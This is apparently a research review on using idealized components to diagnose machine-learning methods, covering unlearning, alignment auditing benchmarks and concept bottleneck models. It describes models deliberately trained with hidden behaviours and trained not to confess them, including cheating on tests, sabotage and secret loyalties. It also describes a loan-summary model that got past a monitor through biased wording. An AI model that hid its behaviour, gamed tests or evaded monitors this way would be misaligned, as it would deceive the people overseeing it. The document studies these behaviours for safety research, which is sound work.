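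The evidence is weaker for realistic models and tasks. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP with seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more robust, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and usefulness. The researchers think they trained the student too little, since the repair text was only 0.015% of the size of the pretraining corpus. That may be right, but they had no Gemma trained on filtered data to show how much robustness was possible.

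The synthetic tasks were also unusually clean. Korean made up half of the pretraining data and is easy to tell apart from English. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous overlaps with ordinary biology, so it is harder to define and harder to suppress without damaging related knowledge.

Replacing most of the weights may not be necessary either. Lee and colleagues' swap is evidence against one way of changing a trained model, adjusting it until its outputs look right. Some methods from 2026 keep the weights but try to choose more carefully what to change. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robust update concentrates on the weights that matter for the forget set and avoids those that matter for the retain set, and that the total distance the model moves is a poor guide to robustness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components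 of a model's internal representations. On WMDP, this lowered the accuracy that attackers could recover and left MMLU scores about the same. In the Zephyr test, adding the method from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* left the model with 64% wrong answers after relearning on 60 examples, compared with 37% without it.

### Attribute-to-Delete and the missing target

An earlier study, *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024), ran the same kind of swap with encouraging results. It used image classifiers, for which someone may ask a company to delete particular photographs from the training data. Many unlearning methods raise the model's error on those photographs but have no way to determine when to stop. A classifier retrained without one photograph of a cat may still recognise it because the training data included plenty of other cats, and in that case unlearning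 shouldn't raise the error. The paper calls this the missing targets problem. It found that, with one popular method, the error reached the right level at different times for different photographs, and for many it then rose too far.

They first assumed they had the missing targets, the outputs of a model retrained without the photographs, and fine-tuned the original classifier to match them on the forget set plus a small sample of the retain set. After this step, which they call oracle matching, the classifier's outputs were close to the retrained model's on images it hadn't been tuned on. Oracle matching used less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

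The choice of examples mattered even with perfect targets. In a small linear problem with 100 examples, five of which were to be forgotten, matching the retrained model on only the retained examples made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the required change lay in directions that those examples could affect.

Having shown that matching would work, Georgiev and colleagues looked for an attainable source of targets. They used datamodels, which predict how a model's output would change if its training set were different. For an image x,

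target(x) = current output(x) − sum of βᵢ(x) over the examples i in the forget set

where βᵢ(x) is the estimated effect of training example i on the output for x. If the current output is 5, and two deleted photographs contributed 1.2 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the target is 3. Matching these predicted targets worked nearly as well as matching the real ones, so inaccurate predictions cost little.

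In the experiments, the estimates of βᵢ came from training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random parts of the data. The researchers don't count this training in the computation for each unlearning request, because a developer does it once and can reuse the estimates. A faster estimator used about a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though still better than earlier unlearning methods.

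Both studies tested an idealized target before building a substitute, and the results determined what to build. Georgiev and colleagues found that unlearning succeeded with the idealized targets, so they worked on predicting those targets. Without the test, Lee and colleagues might also have worked on better targets, even though the problem was in the weights.

Matching succeeded in one study and failed in the other mostly because the tests differed. Georgiev and colleagues compared outputs, whereas Lee and colleagues also retrained the model on what it had lost. Georgiev and colleagues point out that matching works because a model with the right outputs exists close to the original. Lee and colleagues attribute the easy recovery of the lost ability to this same closeness. Matching outputs may be enough for a deletion request, but it isn't enough for a dangerous ability in a model that strangers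 can fine-tune.

Newer work still scores methods mainly by how closely they match a retrained model's outputs. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports that its language models end up, on average, within 0.019 of the retrained model, 3.7 times closer than the next best method. Not having a retrained model to compare against also remains a practical problem. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) tried to remove single years from financial forecasting models. One method came close to the right error for one model design, but only because its fixed stopping threshold happened to be near the right value. None of the approximate methods removed the need to check against a retrained model.

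### Relearning compared with a retrained model

A relearning test needs a filtered model for comparison, because a model that was never trained on something may also learn it quickly. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran this comparison on small image generators. They removed the digit 1 from a model that draws handwritten digits, and male faces from a model that draws faces. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on 20 of the forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much the share of forgotten images in its output changed. They divided this by the same change in a retrained model, so a ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recovered faster than a model that had never seen the images before fine-tuning.

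For faces, every method scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so the models probably still held what they seemed to have lost. For digits, the methods that kept the images recognisable scored between 0.26 and 0.29. Those models resisted relearning more than the retrained model did, so they also differed from the ideal, but in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set, scored 0 on digits, but it also ruined the images, and a broken model resists relearning too. Each ratio comes from a single run with 128 generated images, so the differences between methods mean little, but the contrast between the two datasets is large.

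Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, allowed for the differences between retrained models by training ten of them. They removed one class of object from an image classifier, fine-tuned the result on five images of that class, and counted the epochs (passes over the images) until it recognised the class 90% of the time:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
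|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

All four unlearning methods had first brought accuracy on the class down to about zero. During relearning, the SSD and POUR-D models regained accuracy sooner than any retrained model. The Amnesiac model didn't regain it in the time allowed, so a model can appear to have forgotten a class and also resist relearning it.

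Yong and colleagues also prove that a classifier can match a retrained model's outputs on every training image and still differ from it internally. Such a difference can be harmless. For example, doubling the inputs to a linear final layer and halving that layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged. The recovery described earlier is therefore better evidence of leftover knowledge than the internal mismatch is.

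A model can match a filtered model's outputs on some wordings of a fact but not on others. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, then tried to remove some of the facts. They compared the results with models that had learned only the other facts. Unlearned models that matched these closely on the wordings used in training still retained the facts they were meant to forget when the wording changed. On paraphrases, their loss was 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, which means they gave the right words about 17 times the probability. Lee and colleagues matched predictions across ordinary running text, which leaves less room for this problem, but a team that matches a filtered model on a short list of questions could easily be misled.

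### Which data the ideal model should leave out

"Never trained on the unwanted data" can mean two things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything of that kind. Suppose the forget set is 1,000 Korean documents from a corpus that contains a million of them. A model retrained without those 1,000 would still know Korean, so it would be a perfect oracle for a deletion request from the people who wrote them but useless as an oracle for removing the language.

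Lee and colleagues could leave out all the Korean because they had assembled the corpus themselves. But Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be unable to list every example that contributes to a dangerous ability. The filtered model would then have some of that ability, and so would a model that an unlearning method had made to match it perfectly.

The result of unlearning can depend on the order of training as well as its content. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. The resulting change in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned the unwanted dataset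 last.

They also prove, for a linear model, that unlearning makes the predictions of two models diverge if the models learned the same data in opposite orders. After t steps of gradient ascent, the squared distance between their predictions grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set and the step size. If ρ were 0.1, 25 steps would multiply this lower bound by about 117. Eventually, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one. The proof applies to methods that use only the forget set, so it doesn't cover those of Lee and colleagues and Georgiev and colleagues, which also trained on retained data and had explicit targets.

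## Auditing tools and the investigators who use them

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as a habit of deferring to users who are wrong or a secret loyalty to one country. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the search missed it. In an auditing game, one team therefore trains a model to have a known problem, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The planted behaviour is a constructed truth, like the rule about the sun in the poem task. It gives researchers the right answer in advance, while the unlearning experiments needed a second model, trained on filtered data, to establish what success would look like. Researchers can then check separately whether a tool produced evidence of the behaviour and whether the investigator named it.

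People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In a hidden-goal game that human teams had played earlier, one agent working alone found the goal in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had developed the agent on this game.

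### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets, 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One version always praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the test cases.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The models trained on documents then admitted their behaviour on about half of the test prompts. To make the models harder to audit, the researchers trained all of them not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on replies with the confessions edited out or KTO, which also penalised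 the confessing replies. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target and set its instructions. There are 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each add a different tool, and the agent makes 16 attempts on each model in each configuration. In each attempt, it writes 25,000 tokens and then names ten candidate behaviours, and a separate model judges whether any of them matches the planted one.

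Three of the tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of its own, and with text completion it continues a piece of raw text outside any chat. Each of these also has a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Petri is a separate program that holds hundreds of conversations with the target, and the agent can read summaries of the 50 most suspicious. Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The main results were:

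| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different target models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents, but averaged only about 31% on the models trained on chats. On the hardest group, trained on chats and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 points.

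### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent in two ways. In the single-turn test, they ran each tool on fixed prompts, put all the output into one prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess ten behaviours from it. In the strong-evidence test, a judge model that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output revealed it or at least pointed to the right area. A tool passed on a target if at least 10% of its outputs counted as strong evidence.

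The judge in the strong-evidence test is an oracle for the interpreting part of the audit, because it has the answer and the investigator does not. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour, so the test separates the quality of the tool from the difficulty of guessing.

Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, they chose the strength of honesty steering based on how much evidence it produced on 12 of the models while the replies stayed coherent. With that setting, the agent did 13 points worse than with chat alone.

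The first of their three explanations is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

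Noisy tools can also draw an agent away from searches that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri did help agents find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts instead of 17. But they found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, against 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they suited few of the planted behaviours. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults, much like the debate judges who accepted a critic's objections without checking them.

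The third explanation is that an agent may see the right evidence and still not think of the right behaviour. On a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Another model becomes steadily more excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

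One model argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with a document-trained version of the model identified this behavior in one of 16 attempts, and an agent with the autoencoder's features identified it in eight. Activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, raised the number to 14.

The two tests show that a useful signal often exists and is lost somewhere between the tool and the agent's final list. They don't show how much of the loss each explanation accounts for. The researchers didn't idealize one step at a time, but support the explanations with examples and counts from the agents' transcripts.

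The single-turn tests and the agent's audits also differ in more than the investigator. For text completion, the single-turn test sampled 50 completions of the word "Dear", whereas the agent chose its own openings. The autoencoder's output came from one question in the single-turn test and from 50 in the audits. A tool could therefore do better or worse with the agent partly because it produced different output. The researchers could easily remove this difference by having Haiku guess from only the output that each agent had collected.

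### What scaffolding replaces

An investigator has to think of varied prompts, run them, pick out the important replies and turn them into a hypothesis. Scaffolding handles the first two jobs and leaves the other two to the agent, so it replaces only part of the investigator. It raised the success rate for text completion by about 23 percentage points.

The auxiliary model that writes the prompts is also Claude Haiku 4.5, so it has no more knowledge than the investigator. This suggests that the agent could have written good prompts but didn't write enough of them, which fits the first explanation. Scaffolding isn't an oracle, since anyone can deploy it, so 58.0% is not a ceiling on what better prompts could achieve.

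Scaffolding also gives the agent more to read. One call can return the results of 100 prompts, and tool output doesn't count towards the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. An agent that tried 100 prompts by hand would use much of that limit writing them. Some of the 23 points may therefore come from a larger budget. Running the plain tool with a much higher limit would show how many.

Scaffolding helped little with the models trained on chats and then with KTO. Either the agent can't interpret the output of text completion, user sampling and prefilling on these models, or these tools produce no useful evidence, regardless of the number of prompts.

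### Two swaps that would locate the loss

One informative swap would keep the agent and replace the tool's output with perfect evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues could take this evidence from tests they have already run. To check that they had successfully planted a behaviour in each model, they ran 50 scenarios on it that were designed to bring out the behaviour, and scored how clearly the replies showed it. They could give the agent the ten clearest conversations without saying what to look for. A written description of the behaviour would make the task too easy, because the agent could copy it into its list.

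If the agent then named the behaviour in nearly every attempt, that would show it can interpret good evidence, and the shortfall would come from the tools or how the agent uses them. If it still succeeded only 40% of the time, better tools would not help much until the agent improved.

This swap needs a control, because an agent might repeat whatever the evidence suggests without checking it against the target. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) has a suitable design for agents that look things up. It compares an agent's scores with its normal sources, with the correct answer placed in a source, and with a wrong answer placed in the same way. Agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on the answer being correct and not just on having an extra source. The matching control in an audit would be ten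 clear conversations from a model with a different planted behaviour. A careful agent would question the target, fail to reproduce that behaviour and keep looking. If the agent's success rate fell well below 35.5%, the misleading evidence would be hurting its performance.

Existing work comes close to perfect evidence in one case. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own planted behaviour when asked. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%), yet an agent with the add-on succeeded in only 59% of attempts. The 30-point gap is not all due to the agent, because the add-on also invents behaviours, and one correct description is hard to pick out among many wrong ones. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the rate of correct descriptions doesn't show whether an auditor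 would find the behaviour in practice.

The other swap would keep the tool's real output and give it to an expert. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, scored them and wrote an overall report. The report and average scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits could also read the conversations, and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

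The evidence was therefore in the tool's output, and the automated auditor lost it when combining the results. Its summaries of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left out several clear examples, and averaging hid them among many milder faults. The expert had an easier task than AuditBench's agent, though, because he knew he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it. The result is also based on one person and five models.

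On AuditBench, a team could run both swaps on the same targets and read the results together:

| Agent with perfect evidence | Expert with the tool's real output | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The tool's output, which is too weak or too noisy for anyone |
| Fails | Succeeds | The agent's interpretation |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The agent's handling of noise, since it copes with clean evidence and the expert copes with real output |
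| Fails | Fails | Both, or something outside them, such as the judge that scores the guesses |

The strong-evidence test helps with the first row. If the judge that was given the answer finds plenty of evidence but the expert doesn't name the behaviour, the evidence is recognisable only in hindsight. In the last row, the team would also need to give the expert perfect evidence. Each human expert could audit a given behaviour only once, so experts would be scarce and a much stronger model might have to stand in for them.

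These swaps would also inform a disagreement about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. On average, tools that look inside the target did no better than chat alone except on the easiest group, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Commenting on the announcement of *AuditBench*, one reader took this as evidence against using interpretability for audits, particularly because the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not inspection. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against the current tools and less against the whole approach. The agent's scores can't settle this, since the agent may fail to use good evidence from a tool. If experts with the same output also did no better than with chat, that would be much stronger evidence against the tools.

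### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Constructed ground truth is reliable only if the planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to find than natural ones. They trained each behaviour directly into the model, and earlier research found that such narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely through that activity.

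Later tools use this concentration. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. This greatly improved results on the models trained on documents, but hardly at all on those trained on chats. *LoRAcles* (2026) introduces models that read the weights added by fine-tuning and answer questions about them, with the best results on AuditBench at the time. An auditor without an earlier version of the model, or looking for a fault that predates fine-tuning, would lose much of this advantage.

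If tools bring out planted behaviours more easily than natural faults, a benchmark built on planted behaviours will overstate how often audits fail because of the investigator. The tool may be the weaker part in an audit of a natural fault.

The planted behaviour may also not be the only unusual thing about a model. Llama has quirks of its own, so an agent can report a real fault and still fail the test. Training can add others by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their first models didn't stop at the end of a reply and went on to invent the user's next message. This fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models trained with KTO. A bug had put user messages in place of the model's replies in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst affected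 model, the share of replies flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

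## When an idealized part gives a false reading

An oracle can mislead even when it is built correctly, and the problem is usually not visible in its score.

### Ceilings that are too low

In the preference-shift experiments of Le and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict preferences on Anthropic Helpful from a smaller Qwen model's labels. The supervisor scored 71.05%. The large model scored 71.31% when it trained on correct labels, and that score served as the ceiling. Four students, each with a different training method, scored as follows:

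| Training method | Score | Points above the supervisor | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 73.80% | +2.75 | 1,058% |
| Confidence term | 72.77% | +1.72 | 662% |
| Plain weak labels | 71.50% | +0.45 | 173% |
| SEAM | 67.63% | −3.42 | −1,315% |

The percentages are huge because the formula divides each student's gain by the ceiling's gain, which is only 0.26 points, or about six of the 2,332 test pairs. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the ceiling beat the supervisor by 0.08 points, or about one of 1,222 test pairs. A student trained with the confidence term beat its supervisor by 1.23 points there, so Le and colleagues report a gap recovered of 1,537.5%.

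Such a ratio can also change sign by chance. Over three seeds, the ceiling on Anthropic Helpful had a standard deviation of 0.72 points and the supervisor's score 0.65, so the standard error of the 0.26-point gap is about 0.56. ANCHOR's figure would have been −1,146% if the ceiling had come out half a point lower, and 218% if it had come out a point higher. A reasonable rule is to compute the ratio only when the gap is several times its standard error, and otherwise to give the gain in points.

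ANCHOR's 2.49-point lead over the ceiling is about four standard errors, so it is harder to explain by chance. But the student and the ceiling model differ in their training recipe as well as their labels, so the proper ceiling would be a model trained with ANCHOR on correct labels.

That doesn't explain every case. A Llama student trained on plain weak labels scored 90.83% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on correct labels scored 89.28%. The supervisor's labels are probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so they may smooth out odd judgments in the original labels. Christiano and colleagues were similarly surprised to find a learned reward easier to train on than the true one.

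When Le and colleagues tested on a different dataset from the one used for training, plain weak labels also did better than correct labels from the same source in 9 of the 24 combinations of model, source and target, by up to 1.85 points. A model trained on correct labels may learn the source dataset's peculiarities more thoroughly, which is a disadvantage on other datasets.

A ceiling can even fall below the supervisor's score. The large Qwen model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.40% on Anthropic Helpful, while the small supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 scored 59.43%. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* explains how a lack of pretraining could produce a much larger shortfall. In its theoretical setup, the concept is a direction in a space with d dimensions, and learning means turning towards it. Without pretraining, the model starts in a random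 direction, whose correlation with the right one is only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The paper shows that training on correct labels brings this model no closer if the concept has no simple linear or quadratic trend and the size of the training set grows in proportion to d. The paper also assumes that the weak supervisor already points partly in the right direction.

If the ceiling is below the baseline, the ratio computed from it can still look normal. Suppose a supervisor scores 70, the ceiling is 60 and the student scores 65. The fraction of the gap recovered is (65 − 70) / (60 − 70), or 50%, although the student is worse than its supervisor. A student that scored 75 would get −50%. A quick check that the ceiling is above the baseline rules this out.

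### Later parts that expect imperfect input

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists had rated. At test time, they replaced the predicted concepts with the radiologists' ratings, which is an oracle swap of the first step.

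One version trained the second step on the true concepts, and another trained it on the first step's predictions. Without any replacement, the version trained on predictions had a typical error of 0.418 grades, against 0.435 for the other, a difference within the noise. When all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, the version trained on true concepts did better, because the other had adapted to predicted values, which follow a different distribution.

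Replacing a model's concepts with the true ones worked worst when training had put little weight on matching the named concepts. In that model, the replacement slightly raised the error. In other versions, correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Someone who tested only the first model might have concluded that better concepts don't help with grading arthritis.

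The format of the oracle's output matters too. Koh and colleagues also trained models to identify bird species from concepts such as wing colour. In some of these models, the second step took raw scores with no fixed range as input, so it could not use a plain "yes" from the oracle. The researchers instead substituted a very high or very low score from the training data. A version trained to use probabilities had a higher error without the oracle (22.4%, compared with 19.9%), but it improved more when given true concepts.

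A team can check for mismatch by retraining the later parts on ideal input. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores the mismatch as the accuracy of a second step retrained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the existing second step when it receives true concepts. Suppose a system's accuracy is 80 with its own concepts, 76 with true ones, and 91 with true ones after retraining. The mismatch score is 15. Without retraining, the concepts seem not to be the problem, but retraining shows that true concepts can raise accuracy by 11 points. The 76 is still useful because it predicts what will happen if the team puts a better concept detector into the current system without changing anything else.

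The later steps of a method also have to be retrained for the specific swap being tested. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that identify 200 bird species from 50 named concepts plus a side channel of unnamed information, which makes up for whatever the concepts miss. The oracle corrects the concepts but leaves the side channel unchanged. If the second step has learned to use the two together, mistakes included, correcting the concepts can make its predictions worse.

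Correcting all 50 concepts raised these models' average loss by 0.0198. After Verghese and colleagues added a training term that rewards good answers when every concept is correct, the same correction lowered the loss by 0.0019. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, the loss rose above its uncorrected value at some point in 91.2% of the orders. That percentage counts any increase, however small, and the highest loss was on average only 0.0054 above the starting value. Another training term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss, reduced that average increase to 0.0004 and the share of affected orders to 51.4%. Accuracy at naming species stayed close to 78% throughout.

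A team that retrains on fully ideal input and then tests a half-ideal version can therefore get a false reading, so it should retrain for each combination it tests. Even then, the ceiling applies only to the design of the later part that was tested. Koh and colleagues found that a simple linear second step gained less from true concepts than a more flexible one, and they could not explain why. Both had trained on true concepts and had been about equally accurate beforehand.

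### Oracles that contain the answer

The concept labels for the bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. All photographs of a species therefore have the same 112 yes-or-no values. If no two species have the same list of values, the list identifies the species, and the second step can be a simple lookup. A high score with all the true concepts would then be weak evidence that recognising birds by their attributes works on individual photographs.

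Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason, and because real experts make mistakes. To limit the problem, they corrected a concept only when the relevant part of the bird was visible. The arthritis ratings are a fairer oracle because patients with the same grade can have different ratings, although radiologists decide the grade from the same signs the ratings describe.

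A team can find this kind of leak by asking what information the oracle has that a flawless version of the real part could not have. A flawless concept detector would have only one photograph to work from, with no information about how most members of the species look. Labelling each photograph separately removes the leak but brings back the noise, so neither kind of label gives a reliable upper bound on performance.

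A team can roughly measure how much of the answer an oracle gives away by predicting the final answer from the oracle's output alone, with the simplest possible rule, and comparing this floor with the full method's score. Suppose the developers of the dishonesty detector had verified their "perfect" features by checking which ones separated honest from dishonest answers in the test set. The detector scores 88 with those features and perfect labels. If a rule that flags any answer with an active feature scores 87, the features already contain the verdict, and training the detector adds one point. The team can also give the method a wrong answer in the oracle's format, as Luo and Peng did with their agents, to test whether it merely repeats what it receives.

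Information can also leak through the learned part, and then the real version may beat the oracle. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines concept leakage as the amount by which a model using predicted concepts beats the best possible predictor that sees only the true ones. A predicted concept, such as whether a wing is red, is usually a number like 0.83, and its exact value can carry further information about the species. Replacing 0.83 with 1 corrects the concept but discards that information. The definition does not apply to models with a deliberate side channel, which can legitimately beat a predictor that sees only concepts.

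Floors also expose this leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one model that predicts the answer accurately from concepts unrelated to it, and another that does so from empty concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more detailed test. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then trains two simple classifiers on the least relevant ones, one using the true values and the other using the model's predictions. If the second does better, the predictions contain information that the concepts' names don't suggest. In a model like that, a swap that doesn't improve accuracy could mean that the predicted concepts were already good, or that the leak raised accuracy as much as the errors lowered it.

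### Ideals that do not fit the model

Makelov and colleagues warn that comparing an SAE with their ideal features could be unfair to it. Features other than the two names and their order might describe GPT-2 Small equally well, and an SAE that found those would look worse than it is.

They reduced this risk by requiring the ideal features to reconstruct the activations and control the model's answer before using them as a standard. They also tried other sets of attributes, but none did better, and one richer set ended up approximating the same features.

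Makelov and colleagues' control test also doesn't assume that the SAE divides the task up as people would. To change Mary to Anna, they take the activation from a matching prompt about Anna and search for the few features whose removal or addition brings the original activation closest to it, rather than looking for a "Mary" feature. They repeat the search for every prompt, so an SAE that uses different features in different sentences can still pass. When the SAEs split the order of the names into ten or more features, the researchers said this need not be a failure, because a simple two-way split may not be part of the most compact description of what the model does.

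This check is informative only when the ideal features succeed. Here they controlled the model, so they are evidently close to something it uses. If they had failed, the researchers could not have told whether the model lacks sparse features for the task or whether the chosen attributes were wrong. Trying several candidate ideals reduces this ambiguity but cannot remove it.

Labels can also be the wrong choice of idealized part, because the datasets that Le and colleagues compared follow different standards. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred reply is the safer of two, while RAIL combines several criteria for responsible AI. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Such differences may have contributed to the 58.40% score.

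Before using one standard's labels as an oracle for another, a team can have people label the same few hundred items under both standards. If the two disagree on 20% of the items, a model that follows the first perfectly will score 80% on the second.

### How good the real part has to be

Deliberately making a suitable oracle worse shows how good the real part has to be. In a degraded-oracle sweep, a team starts with the all-oracle version and adds error to one part in steps, retraining and measuring the whole method after each step until it stops working.

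Suppose the developers of the dishonesty detector would accept a score of 80. They keep the perfect features and flip a growing share of the perfect labels. In one series they pick the labels at random. In the other they flip only the labels of dishonest answers that sound convincing, since people are likely to get those wrong. The invented scores are:

| Wrong labels | Random errors | Errors on convincing lies |
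|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 88 |
| 5% | 87 | 80 |
| 10% | 84 | 72 |
| 15% | 80 | 66 |
| 20% | 75 | 61 |

The team then checks its real labellers against answers whose honesty it knows, and finds that they are wrong 15% of the time. If these errors were random, the detector would just reach 80. But with real labels and perfect features it scored only 66, which matches the series with errors on convincing lies. Labellers who make that kind of mistake must be wrong no more than 5% of the time, a third of the limit from the random series.

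A team that doesn't know what kind of mistakes its labellers make can run the sweep from the other end, starting with the real labels and correcting a random third of the mistakes, then two thirds. This brings the error rate from 15% to 10% and then 5%. The remaining mistakes are real, so the team does not have to imitate them. Koh and colleagues did something similar by correcting concepts a few at a time. The scores between the two ends may not rise steadily, as happened with the bird models that had a side channel, so it is worth trying several random selections at each level.

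The table has nine settings, so three seeds each would take 27 training runs. A team with less computing power could start by testing the error rate it thinks it can achieve. To estimate that rate, it might pay experts who have search tools to label 200 answers. If they get 12% wrong, the true rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%, so the experts almost certainly miss the 5% requirement. At 12%, the detector would score about 70. The team would need a better source of labels or a method that tolerates these errors.

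### When nobody has the ground truth

A sweep needs correct answers for at least part of the data, and some alignment problems don't have them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem for deception detection. A deception detector should raise an alarm when an AI system tries to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. To test it, researchers need examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest. But the label depends on what the model believes and wants, which often can't be determined from its words alone.

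One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be misleading its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues give a similar case in AI. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned a habit with no plan behind it.

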